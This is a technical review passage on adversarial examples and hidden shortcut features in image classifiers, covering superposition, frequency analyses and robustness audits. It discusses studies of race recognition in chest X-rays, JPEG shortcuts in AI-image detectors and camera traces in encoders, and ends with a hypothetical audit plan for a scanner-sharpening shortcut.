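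Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, more superposition made networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they estimated superposition indirectly, from how well a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that a formula for the best attack does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

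Superposition could also explain the shifted-label result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates interfering mixtures of useful features, from which a new network can learn something about the target class, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the experiment still shows that the small changes carry predictive information, but it is weaker evidence that normal photographs contain the same faint patterns, because the attack could have produced them by exploiting overlaps between the network's features.

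### Why "non-robust" does not mean "high-frequency"

People can't see the changes that an attack makes, and early defenses that blurred or compressed images seemed to work. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) blames these two observations for the common belief that attacks work through high frequencies, and finds instead that the frequencies depend on the dataset. Other measurements also contradict the belief:

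- In an ordinary network studied by Yin and colleagues, successful attacks spread their changes evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so the changes stood out there, but filtering out high frequencies did not make a network robust.
- *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that slow changes fooled leading ImageNet defenses about as easily as undefended networks.
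- *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those for Tiny ImageNet were mainly sensitive to low ones. The spectrum also depended on the model.
- *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets and found the changes mostly in the upper part of the low-frequency range. No wavelet separated them completely from the image.

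The attack can also distort the spectrum. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, a common method changes every pixel by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. For the earlier detector that adds up 50 waves, taking signs moves about a third of the power to waves the detector doesn't use. An auditor measuring a spectrum should therefore limit the total distance $\varepsilon$ instead and follow the gradient itself.

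Goh's formula shows what is right about the belief. In the idealized photograph from earlier sections, the standard deviation in the direction of a wave with $r$ cycles is about $7.8/r$. For an adversary with $\varepsilon=1$, or about one gray level per pixel in a gray image of 224 × 224 pixels, this gives

$$\text{robust usefulness}\approx\text{usefulness}-\frac{r}{7.8}.$$

Usefulness can't exceed 1, so any single wave with more than about 8 cycles is non-robust in such photographs. A wave with only 2 cycles and a usefulness of 0.2 is also non-robust, since 0.2 − 0.26 is negative. In Goh's measurements on CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs, faster patterns also tended to be less useful and less robust. But strong patterns can be robust even when they are fast. For example, a fast wave 20 gray levels high that differs between the classes would be robust, because it makes the images vary a lot in its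 direction.

Fourier methods can therefore find a non-robust feature only if it occupies a few coefficients, as the planted waves do. A useful extra test is to limit an attack to one frequency band at a time and record the smallest change that alters the prediction, but this measures the classifier's sensitivity to the band rather than its reliance on it. Because attacks follow the gradient, their spectra can also contain the peaks that ResNet-50's striding produces in the gradient at multiples of 7 cycles.

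### Checks on a given model

An auditor can begin by measuring accuracy under small attacks of several sizes. Weak attacks make a model look safer than it is, so the auditor should increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Ilyas and colleagues used up to 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues recommend AutoAttack, which combines several methods.

A poor score means little, because the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95 percent to zero. A model that stays accurate can't depend mainly on features that an attack of that size would reverse, but it may still use frequency shortcuts, which can accompany higher accuracy under attack.

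Random noise cannot replace a deliberate attack in this test. The 28-cycle wave detector made almost no errors with noise of 25 gray levels, but a deliberate change of 2 gray levels per pixel would erase its evidence.

If the model fails, the auditor can check whether the attacks carry a predictive feature. This requires the training data and several new networks:

| Test | Result that suggests a predictive feature | Result that suggests a quirk of this model |
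|---|---|---|
| Show the attacked images to networks trained from new random weights | Many give the same wrong class | Almost none do |
| Train a new network on attacked images with shifted labels, then test it on normal images | True labels are clearly more common than chance | Shifted labels dominate and true labels are below chance |

Retraining is a better test than checking whether attacks transfer, because attacks can also transfer between networks whose features overlap in similar ways. The auditor should use ordinary attacks, since Nakkiran's method is designed to avoid predictive features. A negative result doesn't rule out that the model uses hidden features, because visible features may have outweighed them in the new network.

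A second check compares the model with an adversarially trained version that has the same design and training data. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the adversarially trained version was about 4 percentage points less accurate on normal images. This gap doesn't measure the share of decisions that depended on features people cannot see, because the adversarially trained version may use other evidence to reach the same answers, and adversarial training can make a network worse for unrelated reasons. The auditor can learn more from the individual images that only the original model classifies correctly, by testing which frequency bands it needs to classify them.

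The accuracy lost by retraining on robustified images may not all be due to the missing non-robust features. Accuracy fell from 95.3 to 85.4 percent after retraining on the robustified set, but it also fell to 87.7 percent after retraining on the non-robust set, which was made by the same procedure. Most of the loss of about 10 points may therefore come from rebuilding the images, not from removing hidden features. An auditor who uses this check should make both sets and compare them.

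The robustified images also still contain some fragile features. Li and colleagues measured 19 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=0.5$ for a network trained on such images, close to the 22 percent in the original experiment and far below the accuracy of an adversarially trained network. The result depended heavily on training details. Accuracy was 8 percent without random flips, crops or color changes, and 21 percent with all three. If a retrained model is still easy to attack, the auditor can't tell whether the cause is leftover features in the data or the network itself.

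### Why a robust model's heatmap explains only that model

Gradient maps of adversarially trained networks often look much cleaner than those of standard networks, with outlines that people recognize. But adversarial training changes what a network relies on, so a heatmap from an adversarially trained version of a model does not explain the original.

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions and equal spread. An ordinary linear classifier divides the difference between the class averages in each direction by the variance in that direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the variance $v$ were

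$$v_r=\frac v2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac v\lambda+\frac{v^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the strength of the adversary. This hardly affects directions with a large variance but greatly reduces the weight of those with a small one. The gradient can then line up better with the visible difference between the classes.

Two pixels are enough to see the effect. Suppose each class average lies 20 gray levels from the midpoint at a visible pixel, with a standard deviation of 20, and 2 gray levels from it at a faint pixel, with a standard deviation of 1. For an adversary with $1/\lambda=100$, the classifiers compare as follows:

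| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the visible pixel | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Gradient at the faint pixel | 2 | 0.018 |
| Faint pixel's share of the evidence | 80% | 5% |
| Accuracy on normal images | 98.7% | 85% |

The robust classifier's map puts more weight on the visible pixel and looks sensible, and it is correct for that classifier. If it were used to explain the ordinary classifier, it would hide the pixel that supplies most of the evidence. Ilyas and colleagues say that smoothing a heatmap can similarly hide features a model uses.

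Real networks are not linear. The paper's theorem on this alignment also compares the two classifiers only in the worst case over possible class averages, so it doesn't guarantee a cleaner map for every dataset. An auditor can still compare against the twin's map, which may indicate what visible evidence is available. To rely on that map as an explanation, the organization has to use the robust model for its decisions and accept its lower accuracy.

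## What such checks have found in medical, forensic and general-purpose models

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with planted signals and standard photograph collections. Researchers have also suspected that chest X-ray models, detectors of AI-generated images, and the large encoders used in many other image systems rely on cues spread over the whole image.

### Patients' recorded race in X-rays

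Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, investigated why some medical image models work less well for some racial groups. They suspected that networks could recognize patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and which radiologists can't normally tell from an X-ray. A ResNet34 trained to predict it from chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals. Obvious proxies did much worse, with body mass index alone reaching 0.55 and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size reaching 0.65.

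The heatmaps did not explain this. For the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps, and the team found no anatomical structure that the maps consistently highlighted. Covering the highlighted area lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.79 for both Black and White patients, but that drop is hard to interpret without the same test on randomly placed rectangles of equal size. When the researchers removed any one ninth of the image and retrained, the AUROC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one ninth left, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.88.

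They then filtered the images in Fourier space. These are some of the results for recognizing White patients:

| Frequencies left in the images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94 |
| Only diameters 10–25 | 0.86 |
| Only diameters 75–100 | 0.85 |
| Only diameters 125–150 | 0.75 |
| All except diameters 10–150 | 0.82 |
| All except diameters 125–150 | 0.91 |

A diameter of 150 corresponds to 75 cycles per image. The same numbers appear as radii in one caption, and if that is correct, the frequencies are twice as high. The networks did not depend on any single frequency band, although several bands were nearly sufficient on their own. Networks trained on high-pass filtered images still did well when radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

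However, the researchers trained a new network for every row of the table, so their results, like Yin and colleagues' results on filtered photographs, don't show which frequencies the original network used. In a more direct test, the researchers blurred only the test images. According to the preprint's table, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.64 for Black patients and 0.62 for White patients, although the text gives somewhat higher figures. The original network may have depended on fine detail, or the blurred images may have been unfamiliar to it, as in Jo and Bengio's experiment with low-pass photographs.

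Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the cue by location or frequency. Their tests support the conclusion that the information is redundant and widespread, but don't show what the cue is.

One candidate is the number of pixels at each gray level. These counts contain no frequency information, since shuffling an X-ray's pixels would destroy every shape and flatten the spectrum but leave the counts unchanged. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on the counts alone. It separated Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.74 at one of the hospital systems. The paper's main reported figure is 0.77 for all the data combined, but the accuracy and AUROC in that row of the results table appear to be swapped. The groups' counts still differed when the researchers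 used only images from one scanner model, at one tube voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. Networks that saw the full images reached an AUROC of 0.99, so gray levels can explain only part of the result.

Models may also predict race from how staff take the X-ray. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that later work found view position and other technical settings to be major contributors, and *RadDiff* (2026) argues that confounders of this kind largely drive race prediction. View position may contribute little in some datasets. In one dataset, described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam entered from the front in 76 percent of images of White patients and 69 percent of images of Black patients. Predicting race from the view alone would give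 an AUROC of about 0.54. The same paper used generated images to find visible features that models might use, including more conspicuous bones and lower collarbones.

Grad-CAM was more informative in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart scans, where it highlighted fat under the skin and image artifacts outside the heart. Tests on altered images agreed with the heatmaps, since race prediction remained accurate when the researchers removed the heart and became less accurate when they cropped tightly around it.

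### Detecting race is not the same as using it

A network that can recognize race doesn't necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test on X-rays from the same source, using only frontal views, one image per patient and a balanced test set, and got only 0.64. Such figures therefore depend heavily on how researchers select the images.

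Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure use directly. They trained simple classifiers on the output of six frozen encoders, subtracted the part of the output that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, and trained the classifiers again:

| Characteristic | AUROC for detecting it | Average loss in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
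|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The characteristic that was hardest to detect mattered most. But a small nonlinear network could still recover race from the altered output with an AUROC of 0.91, so most of the information had survived. The retrained classifiers could also have switched to other evidence. The result makes it less likely that these models rely heavily on race, but doesn't rule it out.

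It also doesn't show that the models are fair. Their diagnostic AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, far more than it changed when race was removed. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that models appear to use their ability to recognize race in ways that produce unequal results, but they didn't test this themselves.

### Generated pictures or uncompressed files

Detectors of AI-generated images are supposed to find traces left by the generator. Older generators, called GANs, leave regular peaks in the image's frequency spectrum because of how they enlarge small feature maps into full pictures. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced them, leave different traces that vary more from model to model.

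Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, suspected that detectors were using a simpler cue, JPEG compression. In all six datasets they reviewed, most or all of the real photographs had been compressed as JPEGs, while the generated images were lossless PNGs. A detector could do very well on such data by recognizing JPEG compression. Because compression acts on every block of the picture, a heatmap has no particular region to highlight, so they changed the files instead.

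They gave finished ResNet50 detectors generated images that they had compressed. Even light compression sharply reduced accuracy, because the detectors now called many of these images natural. This alone doesn't prove that the detectors had learned to recognize JPEG, since compression might also have erased the generator's traces. The researchers therefore compressed real photographs from a collection stored in PNG format. These contain no generator traces to erase, yet compression still made the detector more likely to call them natural:

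| Version of the real photographs | Classified as natural |
|---|---|
| PNG, as stored | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

This is a better test than any in the race study because it changes one known operation on a finished model and includes a control for the main objection. It shows that JPEG compression affects the detector, but not which pattern the detector responds to. JPEG compression adds boundaries between 8 × 8 pixel blocks and discards fine detail, and the detector could be responding to either.

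The block boundaries probably don't explain the results in this table. The photographs were 1,024 pixels wide, or 128 blocks across. The standard detector first shrinks each picture to 224 pixels, which can hold at most 112 cycles, so the block pattern can't reach the network at its original frequency. Removing a similar amount of fine detail with a smooth low-pass filter would test whether the detector simply treats smoother pictures as natural.

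Image size was a second shortcut. Generators produce pictures of fixed sizes, while photographs vary, and detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data. This showed only after Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detectors without the compression difference, because the original detectors classified almost all of the JPEG photographs correctly at any size. Removing both differences from the training data raised average accuracy on images from other generators by more than 11 percentage points.

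Later tests of detectors should therefore report results for compressed and uncompressed photographs separately. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does this and finds that its own method is unaffected, while some leading alternatives are less consistent. Even a clear peak in a Fourier attribution map would need this check, because diffusion models trained on compressed photographs can reproduce JPEG-like traces.

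### Camera and processing traces in general-purpose encoders

Many image systems now start with a large pretrained encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the embeddings of 47 encoders reveal how a picture was taken and processed. For encoders trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, a simple classifier could identify the JPEG setting or the amount of sharpening or resizing with more than 80 percent accuracy in the best cases. Guessing would give 17 percent for the six JPEG settings and 33 percent for sharpening and resizing.

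The next experiment tested whether these traces affect recognition of image content. The researchers classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar embeddings, and varied which training images shared the test image's processing. For some encoders, accuracy rose when images of the correct class shared that processing and fell when images of the wrong classes did. JPEG had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

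Processing lowers accuracy most when it is correlated with the classes. When all training images were processed one way and the test image another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal, so an auditor who only compresses or sharpens every test image could miss this kind of reliance.

Cameras are harder to study because different cameras photograph different things. To hide the content, Ramos and colleagues covered the middle 95 percent of each picture, which leaves a frame about three pixels wide on a 224-by-224-pixel image. The encoders that match pictures with text still identified the manufacturer correctly more than 20 percent of the time, and some exceeded 30 percent. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the trace is not confined to the subject of the photograph.

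They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested whether an encoder, given one photograph, could pick out the other photograph of the same subject from a set of pictures. One encoder's success rate dropped from nearly perfect to below 85 percent when the incorrect options came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

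The processing experiments show which operation left the trace, because the researchers changed nothing else. The camera experiments can't isolate a single cause, because the two kinds of camera differ in lens, sensor, color and built-in software. The researchers didn't use a frequency filter in either set of experiments to find which frequencies carry the trace. Training an encoder with random color changes and blur weakened the traces considerably, but one family of encoders had weak JPEG traces without such training, so it can't be the only reason for weak traces.

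### An audit plan for two scanners that sharpen differently

A hypothetical hospital classifier flags pneumonia in chest X-rays. Half of its training images come from a scanner in the emergency department, where 40 percent show pneumonia, and half from a scanner in the outpatient clinic, where 10 percent do. Only the clinic's scanner sharpens its images. A model that used only the scanner's identity to predict pneumonia would have an AUROC of 0.70, so training would strongly favor learning the difference. The scenario is realistic, since *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists acquisition site and scanner manufacturer among the known shortcuts in medical imaging.

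**Begin with a swap.** The auditor should first give each image the other scanner's sharpening and run the finished model again. The patient, the disease and any markings stay the same, so each image is its own control. A common form of sharpening, which Ramos and colleagues also used, is

$$\mathrm{sharp}(x)=a\,x+(1-a)\,\mathrm{blur}(x),$$

where $a=1$ leaves the image unchanged. If the blur multiplies a wave of frequency $r$ by $B(r)$, sharpening multiplies it by $a+(1-a)B(r)$. Suppose $a=2$, the original image is 2,240 pixels wide, the blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and the network works at 224 pixels. Then sharpening has these effects:

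| Cycles per image | Amplitude multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 28 | 1.27 |
| 84 | 1.94 |

Dividing by the same factors removes the sharpening. None of the factors is below 1, so the division doesn't amplify noise. But it can't recover pixels that the scanner clipped to black or white, so adding sharpening is more reliable than removing it. If the blur had a standard deviation of 1 pixel, sharpening would amplify the highest frequencies the network can receive by only 5 percent, so it would be much less of a concern.

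Commercial scanners may use more complicated processing, so the best swap processes the same raw scanner data with both settings. Otherwise the auditor has to check that the converted images have about the same average spectrum as real images from the other scanner, allowing for the different mix of patients.

**Set the criteria before looking.** The test needs about 1,000 images that the model has not seen, half from each scanner. If the model uses sharpening as a sign of the scanner, then sharpening an emergency image should lower its pneumonia score, and removing sharpening from a clinic image should raise it. Three controls make the result easier to interpret:

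- Sharpening an image and then undoing it should change almost no decisions. If it does, rounding or clipping is affecting the model.
- A copy of the network trained on data where only sharpening predicts the label, as in the recipe for planted waves, should reverse nearly all of its decisions after the swap. If it doesn't, the swap is faulty.
- Another copy should learn from a selection of images in which pneumonia is equally common on both scanners. This shows how much a model reacts to sharpening when sharpening says nothing about the diagnosis.

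The last control is necessary because pneumonia makes parts of the lung look hazy. A model that correctly uses haze as a sign of pneumonia could also give sharpened images lower scores, even if it had learned nothing about scanners.

Suppose the swap changes 60 of 1,000 decisions, 50 of them in the predicted direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a result this one-sided would occur in fewer than one in ten million audits. If the swap changes only a handful of the balanced copy's decisions, the auditor can conclude that the original model uses sharpening as evidence about pneumonia. If it changes just as many, the original model is sensitive to sharpening but probably didn't learn this from the difference between the scanners. The hospital has a problem in both cases, because a technician could change diagnoses by adjusting a setting.

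To clear the model, the auditor could require that no more than four of 1,000 decisions change, which would put the true rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The auditor should also check the scores, because they can shift a lot without crossing the decision threshold, and repeat the swap on images where the signs of pneumonia are faint. Passing these tests would clear the model of relying on sharpening, but it could still recognize the scanner in some other way.

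If the swap changes decisions, the auditor can apply the sharpening to one frequency band at a time, for example below 14 cycles, from 14 to 56, and above 56, to see which part of the difference affects the model. Pixel heatmaps come later and are used to find local marks, such as letters that one scanner prints in the corner. Training a new final layer to identify the scanner is optional, because success would show only that the information is present.

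The auditor should also compare error rates for pneumonia patients in the clinic and healthy patients in the emergency department. These are the patients a scanner shortcut would harm, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

**Write down only what the test supports.** The audit report should name the model version, the image sizes, the exact sharpening settings and the number of images, and give the results of all controls. The conclusion depends on the combination:

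| Decisions changed by the swap | Control result | Wording for the report |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 1,000, mostly as predicted | Balanced copy changes 5 | "The model uses scanner sharpening as evidence about pneumonia." |
| 60 of 1,000, mostly as predicted | Balanced copy changes 55 | "Sharpening affects the model's decisions. We found no good evidence that it learned this from the difference between the scanners." |
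| 3 of 1,000 | Copy trained on sharpening reverses its decisions | "Sharpening changes fewer than 1 percent of decisions. We did not rule out other differences between the scanners." |
| 3 of 1,000 | Copy trained on sharpening does not react | "The test failed and does not clear the model." |

If the model fails, the hospital can retrain it on images with randomly varied sharpening. The auditor then has to repeat the whole plan, because the new model may have switched to another difference between the scanners. The image detectors, for example, still used picture size once compression no longer helped them.
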